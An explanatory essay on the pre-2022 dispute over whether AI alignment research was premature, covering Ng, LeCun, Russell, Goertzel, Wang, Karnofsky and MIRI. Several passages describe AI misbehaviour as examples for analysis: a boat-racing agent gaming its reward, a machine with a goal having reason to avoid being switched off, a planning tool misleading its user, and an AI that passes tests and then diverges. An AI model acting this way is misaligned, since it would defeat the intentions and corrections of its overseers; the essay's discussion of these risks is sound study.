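# Was it too early? The pre-2022 dispute over starting AI alignment research before advanced AI existed

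## What did it mean to call alignment research premature?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Older texts call it "AI safety", "AI control" or "Friendly AI". The people who began it in the 2000s were worried mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and the still more capable "superintelligent" machines that might follow, rather than the programs of their day. Nobody could then describe the architecture of an AGI, meaning what kind of program it would be and how it would learn. Before 2022, many AI researchers accepted the prematurity argument, which held that alignment research should wait because work done before anyone knew the architecture would mostly be wasted. Philanthropists and researchers had to judge this argument when deciding whether to fund alignment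 research or spend years on it.

### An example of the problem

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program that they and their colleagues had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring it more reward, here the game's points. To a human player, the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way along the track and never finished the race, yet its average score was 20 percent above that of human players.

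The program had not malfunctioned. The researchers wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for scoring points, assuming the two would go together. Clark and Amodei concluded more generally that people often cannot specify exactly what they want a program to do, so they reward something easier to measure. The result is funny in a game, but alignment researchers worry about the same gap in a system that is far more capable and can affect far more.

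The boat example also shows why a reasonable person might have advised waiting. Clark and Amodei proposed having the program imitate human players, giving it human feedback on its behaviour, and training it across many similar games. These remedies are for programs that learn from rewards or examples. If AGI had turned out to be a vast body of hand-written logical rules, for instance, they might have been of little use. But it is hard to think of any design for which stating the goal correctly would be no trouble.

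### From two small institutes to a funded field

Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the oldest organisation in the field in 2000, originally to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the institute's own history, by 2003 Yudkowsky had realised that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem.

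The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that in its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director, and that they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. AI became a main subject there partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's whole future, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI had hired its first technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

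Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that building superintelligent machines would probably lead to catastrophe by default, and that preventing it would take a great deal of work. Newspaper columnists replied by listing what existing AI could not do. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, thought this missed the point, because the problem could be large enough to justify serious research at once even if such machines were decades away. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled that people had first told him to come back when anyone besides internet cranks believed in the risk. Once Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking did, the reply became that no real expert in the field believed in it.

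Money arrived in 2015. In January the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer group in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and awarded them about $7 million in total. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, contributed $1,186,000 of this and regarded the competition as the field's first formal call for proposals.

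Open Philanthropy's later grants were larger. In 2016 it gave $5.5 million to launch a centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell (*More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*). In March 2017 it announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, a laboratory it expected to matter greatly if transformative AI came early (Open Philanthropy, 2017). "Transformative AI" is its own term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In October it gave MIRI $3.75 million (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*).

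None of this ended the argument. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) listed "Too Far" first among the objections then in circulation. In 2020, after two decades of hearing that they were too early, MIRI's leaders had grown pessimistic that their own research, or anyone's, would produce results in time.

The sums in dispute were small. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each. The other organisations it listed were too new to have figures. Musk's single gift could therefore have funded both institutes for about five years. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates spending across the whole field at $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at MIRI and FHI, then $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in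 2016. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. These figures are rough. They leave out mainstream computer scientists whose work on checking and controlling software might have proved relevant, and they overstate the growth somewhat because several researchers moved from charities to companies that paid them far more for the same work.

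### "Not yet" and "not dangerous"

Critics of alignment research rarely made only one objection. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, kept a list of his answers to them and labelled each by topic. In Muehlhauser (2015), *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, the answer to the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars, is labelled both "timelines" and "malevolence confusion". The first label concerns when advanced AI might arrive and the second whether it would be dangerous, and a critic can be right about only one of them.

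Some critics held that superhuman AI cannot be built. A report for AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), complained that the report gave no argument or evidence for this. If the critics were right, alignment research aimed at superhuman machines would be pointless at any date rather than premature.

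Others thought that such AI would be harmless. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers built one in. Russell replied that they don't need one, because a machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the objective afterwards. They disagreed about how machines with goals would behave, and that question doesn't depend on when such machines arrive.

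Another complaint was that talk of future AI draws attention away from the harm that existing AI does. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski raised it in a talk that MIRI answered at length in 2017. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, a review of Russell's book in Physics Today, asked why superintelligence should get so much notice when existing AI already threatened privacy, safety and the climate. This objection is about priorities, so it could be sound even if alignment researchers were making excellent progress.

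The prematurity argument does not depend on any of these claims. A person can believe that AGI is possible, that it could be catastrophic and that the subject deserves attention, and still think it is too early to start the research. GiveWell's staff came close to this position before deciding the other way. They found the risks plausible and looked for people who could argue that the risks were not worth preparing for, which they distinguished from arguing that the risks would not materialise. In the same report, they granted that others might do the most important work later, when the danger was nearer and easier to understand, which would make early efforts "redundant or comparably inefficient".

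Conversely, some people doubted the danger but still favoured some of the research. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, expressed overall scepticism about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Yampolskiy quotes that passage as an example of denial. GiveWell quotes a further sentence, in which the panel reported a shared sense that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.

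Belief in a distant arrival date also did not determine which side a person took. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), pointed out that Bostrom had expressly declined to claim that a breakthrough was near. Russell had told a survey that superintelligence was more than 25 years away, but both wanted the work to start immediately.

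### The argument in symbols

Russell's reason was that the right time to start on a problem depends on two things, when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would propose waiting until 2068. The economist Robin Hanson was not persuaded. In Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible* he objected that people were very far from knowing even the rough outlines of such distant systems. The objection exposes something that the asteroid hides. Engineers know from the day of discovery roughly what an asteroid is and how it will move. With AGI, that knowledge has a date of its own, so the argument needs three quantities:

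- *A* is the year in which the architecture of dangerous AI becomes known.
- *T* is the year in which dangerous systems arrive.
- *R* is the research time, the number of years needed to solve the safety problems well enough to use the solutions.

If nobody starts until *A*, the work ends in the year *A* + *R*. Waiting is safe only if

*A* + *R* ≤ *T*, or equivalently *R* ≤ *T* − *A*.

The warning time is *T* − *A*, whereas the lead time runs from whenever safety work starts until *T*.

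Whether researchers can wait and still finish in time depends heavily on *R*, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that *A* is 2035 and *T* is 2045, a warning time of ten years. If *R* is 5, researchers who wait until 2035 finish in 2040, five years early, and anyone who told them in 2015 to do something else gave good advice. If *R* is 15, they finish in 2050, five years too late.

It does not follow that in the second case they should have started in 2015. An early start helps only if some of the work can be done before *A*. Call that part *E*, measured in years of research. The condition becomes

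*A* + (*R* − *E*) ≤ *T*,

and with *R* at 15 it holds only if *E* is at least 5. If every useful experiment needs the real architecture, *E* is zero, and twenty years of early effort leave the finishing date at 2050. The sceptic therefore has two separate ways to be right: the warning time may be long enough, or the early work may be impossible. Yampolskiy lists these as different objections, "Too Far" and "AI Safety Can't be Done Today". His answer to the latter is that researchers had already published a good deal of safety work, which is weak. Nobody doubted that people could write papers before *A*. The doubt was whether the papers would shorten the work that remained.

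In the middle case, early work is possible but inefficient. Inefficiency is a good reason to expect little from each early year, but where the warning time is too short, it is also a reason to start sooner. Suppose that a year of research before *A* achieves only a quarter of what a year afterwards would. Doing five years' worth of it by 2035 then takes twenty years, so the work has to begin in 2015. At full efficiency, it could have begun in 2030.

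*R* can vary. Many researchers with better tools might do in five years what would take a handful fifteen, and a sceptic could reasonably expect more researchers to join once the danger was clear. But people take time to train. GiveWell noted that a mature research effort might need to exist years before advanced AI did, and that nurturing one could be a long project. Spending to increase the number, skill and standing of the people who work on a problem is called field-building, and it is a part of *R* that may not depend on the architecture at all.

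*A* is the hardest of the three to identify, because it may pass without anyone noticing. Engineers could use the right design for years before they agreed that it was the right one, and a researcher waiting for *A* would keep waiting all that time.

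## What did Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars claim?

Andrew Ng made the most quoted version of the prematurity argument. By early 2015 he had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and become chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. A reporter from the news site Fusion asked him about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI. Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars".

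Ng went on to imagine that, hundreds of years from now, people might have colonised Mars, and settlers might be dying of pollution on an overcrowded planet. Someone could then ask how he can fail to care about them. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said that AI that turned evil might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that he did not know how to work on something so distant. The interview is now on Jezebel's website, undated, as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) linked to it on 27 February 2015, so Ng had made the remark by then.

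### How the remark changed

Ng used the comparison for about two more years, more strongly on some occasions than on others. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), a blog post looking back at 2015, gives a version in which he allowed that there "could be a race of killer robots in the far future". *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (May 2015) quotes him calling the hype about such robots an "unnecessary distraction".

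In December 2015, at a symposium at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Ng replaced Mars with the star system Alpha Centauri. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) reported that he was nonetheless glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI and thought it "a great thing to do", but didn't want to spend his own time on it. He used Mars again on 9 March 2016, at the Structure Data conference in San Francisco. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported him saying that he did not object to people starting committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it".

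Ng was much harsher in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an undated Quora answer from his time at Baidu. He added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" and complained that fear of evil AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". In early 2017 he told an audience at Stanford's business school that the worry was only "a little bit like" overpopulation on Mars. But according to Stanford's *Andrew Ng* (2017), he also said there that people were using the hype to whitewash the more serious problem of lost jobs.

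*AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quoted another version of the comparison, ending "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". It contrasted this with an open letter in which 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations to restrain lethal autonomous weapons. This was an odd use of Ng's remark, because armies would build such weapons deliberately and wouldn't need superintelligence to do it. Ng had been talking about machines that turn on people without anyone intending it, though his fondness for the phrase "killer robots" made the two easy to confuse.

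The mild and harsh versions of the comparison give different advice. Alignment researchers had no objection to someone making the career choice to build speech recognition rather than sit on a committee. But telling leaders that they are wasting resources on a phantom is advice for everyone, so it needs better reasons.

### Forecasts and a claim about research

Across these versions, Ng forecast that dangerous AI was perhaps hundreds of years off and that no path led to it from the AI of the day. He also claimed that research on the problem would get nowhere yet and that more immediate problems deserved attention instead. In the symbols of the previous section, he put *T*, the arrival of dangerous systems, perhaps centuries away. He thought that *A*, the date when their architecture becomes known, had not come, and that *E*, the useful work people could do before *A*, was about zero. The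 version with "plenty of time" adds that the warning time, *T* − *A*, would be long enough.

The Fusion reporter pressed Ng on the forecasts and asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years. Ng did not answer yes or no, but said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". His reason was that programs translating between English and Chinese had by then processed nearly all the world's parallel texts, far more language than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way.

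That is good evidence that people learn more from less data, but weaker evidence about when machines will match them, because a machine can make up for learning inefficiently by using more data, if more is available. In his Quora answer, Ng explained that he thought it was not, because nearly all the economic value of AI then came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, and labelled examples are scarce. But he also named learning from unlabelled data as a way round the shortage, and said that everyone in his group hoped for a breakthrough there and "none of us can predict when there will be one". Since he could not predict when a breakthrough would come, he had little basis for ruling out an early one. Large language models, which learn mainly from unlabelled text, came out of this kind of research within a few years.

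Whether there was a path also depends on what counts as one. Ng saw no way for software to become sentient or turn evil, but Stuart Russell's worry doesn't depend on either. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Russell's argument that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the other *n* − *k* to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result terrible. The boat-racing program did this on a small scale. So anyone who asked about badly stated goals in 2016 could see a rough path, even if nobody could say how long it was.

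Ng's forecasts do not establish his remaining claim, which was about research. Some of the groundwork could be possible already even if dangerous AI were centuries away, and all of it could be out of reach even if dangerous AI were twenty years away. Some readers on the forum LessWrong noticed this. In the discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for "unfriendly AI"), one commenter thought that Ng's "I don't know how to productively work on that" was accurate, even for someone who had looked into the subject. But the commenter complained that Ng had not asked whether the problem was worth working on unproductively, and had picked an example, overpopulation on Mars, where the answer was plainly no.

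The comparison is persuasive largely because overpopulation on Mars would be easy to see coming. A colony of a thousand people growing by 3 percent a year would take about 470 years to reach a billion, and every census along the way would show the trend. The remedies, such as sending fewer settlers, are familiar. Waiting is right in that case because there would be centuries of warning and the research would take little time. Applying the same conclusion to AI assumes the point in dispute, that dangerous AI would arrive as slowly and visibly as a growing population.

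Ng's claim about priorities depended on forecasts of when each problem would arrive. At Structure Data he expected AI to replace jobs "in the next couple of years", and he wanted governments to consider a basic income or paying people to study. Job losses should clearly take priority if they are two years away and the risks from advanced AI are several centuries away, but a society can look at both if those risks are only a few decades away. The charge of misallocated resources was weak on any forecast, since the whole alignment field was spending so little. Ng may have had a better case about attention, which is harder to measure.

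### Two official reports

The view had institutional backing by September 2016, when Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, written by a panel of seventeen under the computer scientist Peter Stone. In the summary, the panel said it had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It said that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" and that anyone was unlikely to do so soon. The overview went further, saying there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

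These sentences cover different periods. The panel was looking at a typical North American city up to 2030, leaving out military uses, so "imminent" covers about fifteen years. A reader could accept that claim and still think the research would take twenty years. "Probably even possible" has no time limit, and Russell criticized it. He could not recall serious AI researchers publicly taking such a view before, and he compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected that the researchers were being tribal, uniting against what they took for an attack on their field.

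The panel did support some safety research. It asked governments to remove obstacles to research on "the fairness, security, privacy, and social impacts of AI systems", including laws that might stop outsiders from taking a company's system apart to examine it. It also wanted more public and private money for studies of AI's effects on society, including research on methods to assess and affect safety. Most of this concerned systems that people were already using or soon would be, which is consistent with thinking it was too early to study AGI. The panel also worried that if society met AI mainly with suspicion, the resulting missteps could slow the technology or drive it underground, which would impede work on making it safe.

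The panel was willing to start early on a remote economic question, however. It thought AI might become a radically different way of creating wealth in the longer term, and it wrote that it was "not too soon for social debate" on how to share the proceeds. So distance alone cannot have been its objection. The difference may be that people already know how to debate taxes and incomes, while in 2016 few could say what useful work on superhuman machines would involve. If so, the panel's objection was closer to Ng's claim about research than to his claim about dates.

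The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016 (Inside Privacy, *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). According to Mlot's *White House* (2016), whose full headline included advice not to worry about killer robots, the report called for long-term investment in AI research and for inquiry into the ethics and security of the technology. EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quotes its conclusion that practitioners must make AI systems governable and ensure that "their operation will remain consistent with human values and aspirations". The quoted phrase could serve as a definition of alignment. Ordinary engineering can meet that requirement for a program that sorts photographs, but nobody knew how to meet it for an AGI, and instructing practitioners to do so did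 not give them a method.

### Russell's replies

Russell answered Ng most fully in *Human Compatible* (2019) and in the article he drew from it. He used the example of an asteroid to argue that when to start depends partly on how long preparation takes. People would begin an emergency project at once, he wrote, because "we can't say in advance how much time is needed".

This makes uncertainty about *R*, the research time, a reason to begin. Suppose the danger is 50 years off and preparation is equally likely to take 20 years or 60. In half of the cases, even an immediate start is too late for a complete solution, and every year of delay makes the shortfall worse, even though the average research time of 40 years suggests there is a decade to spare. The argument works for any danger with a date, including one a century away, but it weakens the further away the date is. If Ng was right about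 thousands of years, very few values of *R* would justify starting in 2015.

Russell's asteroid example is a weaker reply to Ng's other claim, that he could not find useful early work to do on AI risk. Once astronomers find an asteroid, they can measure its orbit and engineers can start designing something to deflect it, so the example assumes that useful early work exists.

Russell also replied that Ng had chosen the wrong comparison. Worrying about overpopulation on Mars sounds silly partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there. But companies and governments were already spending huge sums on making AI more capable, Russell wrote, "with very little thought devoted to what happens if we succeed". He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

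This is a fair criticism. It treats the problem as a condition of success rather than a distant side effect of it, and it makes the people who plan the voyage responsible for the air supply. But it also assumes that enough is known about the problem to start work early. That is true of life support on Mars, because doctors know what people need to breathe and astronomers know what the Martian atmosphere contains, so an engineer could begin long before anyone had designed the rocket. The next two sections discuss whether any parts of alignment were like that. Russell thought so, because he held that the fault lay in the standard way of building AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have given it, and that researchers could replace it.

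Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had argued more cautiously when he shared the stage with Ng in December 2015. Conn quotes him as saying that, with a change of this size approaching, it was only responsible to consider its technical, social and legal sides "to whatever extent that we can in advance". He thus allowed that the extent might be small. The psychologist Gary Marcus, on the same panel, avoided this difficulty by saying that people needed to prepare for better AI as well as for AGI, and that security problems had already appeared. Conn, writing for the Future of Life Institute, by then a funder of such research, came away thinking that the panel disagreed more about when to start than about whether to.

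### LeCun and the jet engine

Yann LeCun gave similar advice, though his forecast was much shorter. According to a LessWrong commenter discussing Ng's interview, LeCun said that human-level AI was not near, that important issues would arise when it was, and that for now people should talk about them without acting. In February 2016 he wrote on Facebook that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and that any risk of one was at least "another few decades" away. Muehlhauser replied that this was probably right, and that he and Nick Bostrom had been saying so all along. LeCun's estimate was therefore no argument against their position, and a new field takes about that long to find its problems and train a second generation of researchers.

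LeCun made his best-known comparison later, in an April 2023 Twitter post, where he wrote that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI was like worrying about the safety of turbojet engines in 1920. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post that collects his views, gives his reasoning more fully. He argued that engineers would make AI safe by "iterative refinement", as they had done with cars and aircraft, and that mistakes might hurt some people but would not wipe out humanity. He also said that "until we have a semi credible design, we are discussing the sex of angels", a proverbial example of a learned and pointless debate.

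LeCun's jetliner analogy supports the prematurity argument better than the Mars one. It doesn't involve a timescale of centuries, and it relies mainly on *A*, where the argument is strongest. An engineer in 1920 could hardly have tested the turbine blades of an engine that did not exist. LeCun also conceded that safety would take real work, saying that making jetliners reliable had not been easy and that AI would not be either.

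In June 2023, at a press event in Paris, he moved the date to 1930. Fortune (2023) reported that he had "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought it many years off. His certainty differs considerably from the AI100 panel's "probably even possible". According to TechSpot, he chose the new date because turbojets "were not invented yet in 1930". But Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, and the first turbojet aircraft flew in 1939. Somebody who waited until the profession agreed that the design was credible would have lost much of the warning time.

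The analogy also assumes that people can recover from accidents and learn from them. In a TIME interview, Yann LeCun said that nobody in 1960 would have built a transatlantic jet, skipped the tests and put a thousand people in it, and that airliners had become safe through decades of fine tuning. Aviation could survive its crashes because the damage from each was limited to the aircraft. Nuclear power is a less comforting precedent. Russell points out that the industry's growth collapsed after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and that the capacity it added each year from 1991 to 2010 was about a tenth of the figure just before Chernobyl. The accidents did this damage to the industry without coming near to wiping out humanity. If an AI could resist correction, the first serious accident might leave no chance to improve the design. LeCun thinks that will not happen, but the history of jet aircraft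 is not evidence either way.

In Paris he offered a further safeguard, saying "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". But discovering that a machine is unsafe before it is built is a job for safety research.

His own technical work is hard to reconcile with the comparison to angels. He has proposed a design called objective-driven AI, and according to the forum post, he claims it will make AI safe and steerable. If the design is credible enough to support that claim, other people can test the claim now. He has a different reason for not worrying about today's language models. He agrees with many safety researchers that they are uncontrollable, but thinks they are too weak to be a threat.

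Little seems to have changed by 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun*, a profile last updated that February, puts his estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI at about zero and records his opposition to SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, so the estimate cannot be that low only because he thinks such machines are far off. It also requires confidence that engineers will find the dangerous faults in time, or that people will survive the ones they miss.

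## Why might safety research have to wait until the design of advanced AI is known?

Ng and LeCun thought AGI was too remote, or too vague, to be worth much worry. Others made a stronger case for waiting. They thought AGI was likely this century and might destroy humanity, and some of them were trying to build it, but they doubted that anyone could work out how to make it safe before knowing how it worked.

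### Artificial toddlers

Ben Goertzel was building an AGI system called OpenCog, which the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) had helped to fund in 2008. For a while he also held the title of director of research at the institute. When he wrote about his work in 2010, people influenced by the institute left many comments on his blog saying they hoped he would fail. One compared going ahead without complete certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

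Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He agreed that this could happen in the worst case but saw no good argument that it was likely. He thought a "hard takeoff", in which a machine rapidly improves itself far beyond human intelligence, was very unlikely until some system had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual.

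He also doubted that provable safety was feasible. One reason was that a proof about a physical machine rests on assumptions about physics, which physicists revise. This objection is weak, because it would apply equally to the calculations for a bridge. His other reasons are better. A proof needs a mathematically precise goal, but people understand "safety" and "friendliness" largely through practice and empathy and can't write them down. He also suspected that any system that became highly intelligent on affordable hardware would be unpredictable to some degree. GOLEM, a design he had sketched himself, might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to run.

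Goertzel proposed instead building early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video-game characters and robot maids, and studying their ethics along with their thinking. Researchers would form a theory from what they observed. Humanity could then decide, "based on far better knowledge than we have right now", whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

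Most sciences have developed this way. But researchers who study toddler-level AI systems to learn about safety also learn how to build more advanced ones, which brings the danger closer. Goertzel acknowledged part of this problem. He worried that malicious people might seize the early systems or rush from them to a superhuman one.

### Educating a machine

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, went further in the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (April 2012), a debate with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director. Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. He argued that an adaptive system keeps deriving new goals from its experience, and that these need not follow logically from the goals its designers gave it. He thought its morals would therefore depend mainly on its education, and that no design could guarantee them,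 just as parents cannot ensure that their children never become criminals.

Wang argued that people must understand how a learner learns before they can educate it well. He thought researchers could not work out how to keep an AGI from doing harm until they knew its design. He expected people to learn most of what they needed by interacting with "baby AGIs".

Wang used his own system, NARS, as an example of how much the design could matter. Some of the institute's thinking concerned AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. NARS worked on different principles and did not approximate AIXI at all. Wang said that almost everything Muehlhauser had written about AIXI was therefore irrelevant to NARS and to most other AGI projects.

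Muehlhauser replied that some conclusions hold for a very broad range of designs. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them from change, however much it adapts its methods. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to finish Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, people could confidently predict that it would succeed, even if they knew nothing about how it worked inside. This is a good argument about machines with fixed final goals, but Wang's point was that an adaptive system might not have any, and whether it does depends on its design.

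Muehlhauser also replied that most of the open problems he had listed could be studied without knowing the design of advanced AI. For instance, philosophers and researchers who study how programs learn preferences can work on the problem of determining what people want. He admitted that "Friendly AI" might turn out to be incoherent or impossible, but thought problems often look that way before someone finds the right question.

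One reader of the exchange pointed out that if nobody can make an AGI safe in advance, as Wang's position implies, there is little point in funding safety research but also good reason not to build the AGI. Another objected that most children grow up to be average people rather than Genghis Khan. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

### Google Maps

Holden Karnofsky advised donors as a co-founder of GiveWell. GiveWell (2010) had called the risks and upsides of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed off the subject, but it doubted that the Singularity Institute was a good place to give. In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed the institute with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported its work. Tallinn wanted it to develop safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AGI down if it misbehaved. Karnofsky compared this to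 "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use" (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

He also expected that in any field, including the study of intelligence, people working with computers would surpass unaided people before computers did so alone. He thought researchers would therefore probably acquire much better tools for thinking about AGI before it arrived, which would make work done with the tools of 2011 moot.

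Tallinn accepted that this was possible. But he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster above 10 percent, and felt like a patient with a terminal disease, for whom a badly timed search for a cure is better than none. He also likened the work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was on the call and would later help to train the boat-racing program, doubted that ideas like "friendly AI" would apply to what actually happened. He said that perhaps there was no bomb, or perhaps the actions people thought would defuse it were the ones most likely to set it off. This objection is more serious than the worry that early work would be wasted, because it implies that such work could do harm. A donor should take that risk into account, even if a patient with nothing to lose might ignore it.

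In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky imagined an AGI that worked the same way. Given a goal, it would predict the results of many possible actions and display the best plan, and the user could examine the consequences and change the request. If AGI took this form, he thought, theories about how to give an agent friendly goals might be moot.

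Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that somebody must give a planning program a standard for choosing which plan and which explanation to show. He borrowed an example from a reader, in which the standard rewards accurate predictions that the user believes. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program tells him he will certainly die of it soon. He kills himself in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost, as the program predicted. If the standard is instead how good the user would find the outcome, the program may score better by telling the user something false.

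Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory automatically, and some trading programs buy and sell within microseconds, too fast for a person to approve each trade. People let software act on its own wherever reviewing its advice would be more trouble than it is worth. He concluded that building a safe planning tool would require nearly the same specialists as building a safe agent.

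The reply weakens Karnofsky's claim that a tool would make the institute's work irrelevant, but it leaves open whether those specialists could do anything useful before they had a tool to examine.

### The argument as a whole

Goertzel, Wang and Karnofsky stressed different points, but together they supply an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an AI is safe depends on the details of its design.
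2. Nobody yet knows what the design of AGI will be.
3. Theory without experiments goes astray.
4. Better tools, and test systems too weak to do great harm, will come before the danger.
5. So the same effort will achieve more later.

If the first three premises are true, little useful work is possible before the architecture is known. If the fourth is also true, there will be time to do the work afterwards, and it will go faster then.

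### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky and Amodei, by then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to argue about MIRI's strategy. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, joined them. MIRI published a 62-page edited transcript. Karnofsky began by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told one another that MIRI had a bad strategy, but that he didn't really know what it was doing or why.

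Yudkowsky doubted he could approach an AGI project thirty years later and hand over results that would make its machine safe. He thought the builders would need to have cared about safety from the start. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, whose engineers choose an architecture that lets them guarantee limits on its behaviour, even though another would be easier to build. He guessed that the easiest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which was very different from what a safety-minded designer would choose.

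Steinhardt thought instead that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development they can add it. If they know very little, they have to build safety in from the start, which takes the least technical work but a great deal of outreach, because they must persuade the builders to adopt their approach. If they know a lot, they may be able to make somebody else's design safe. Steinhardt meant this as an objection to MIRI, but it also gives anyone who expects careless companies to choose the design a reason to support technical research, since safety would then have to be added late.

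Amodei tested the claim that safe AI must be built from the ground up. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine that within 10 or 20 years Google had built a vision system as good as the human one, using a neural network that nobody understood in detail, and asked whether he would use it in a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he basically would, if the learning algorithm was well understood and the module only formed beliefs. He wanted rigour in the parts that chose actions and, above all, in those that could rewrite the system. He was willing to reuse pieces of a badly designed AI in a safe one, but he doubted that anyone could make the whole badly designed system safe afterwards.

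Steinhardt and Yudkowsky disagreed about testing. Steinhardt favoured statistical evidence that a system behaves well. Yudkowsky trusted such evidence only while circumstances stayed the same, and he expected superintelligence to change them drastically. He imagined an AI that makes people happy because that is the only way it can make them smile. It passes ten thousand trials, then becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly and covers the world with smiling faces.

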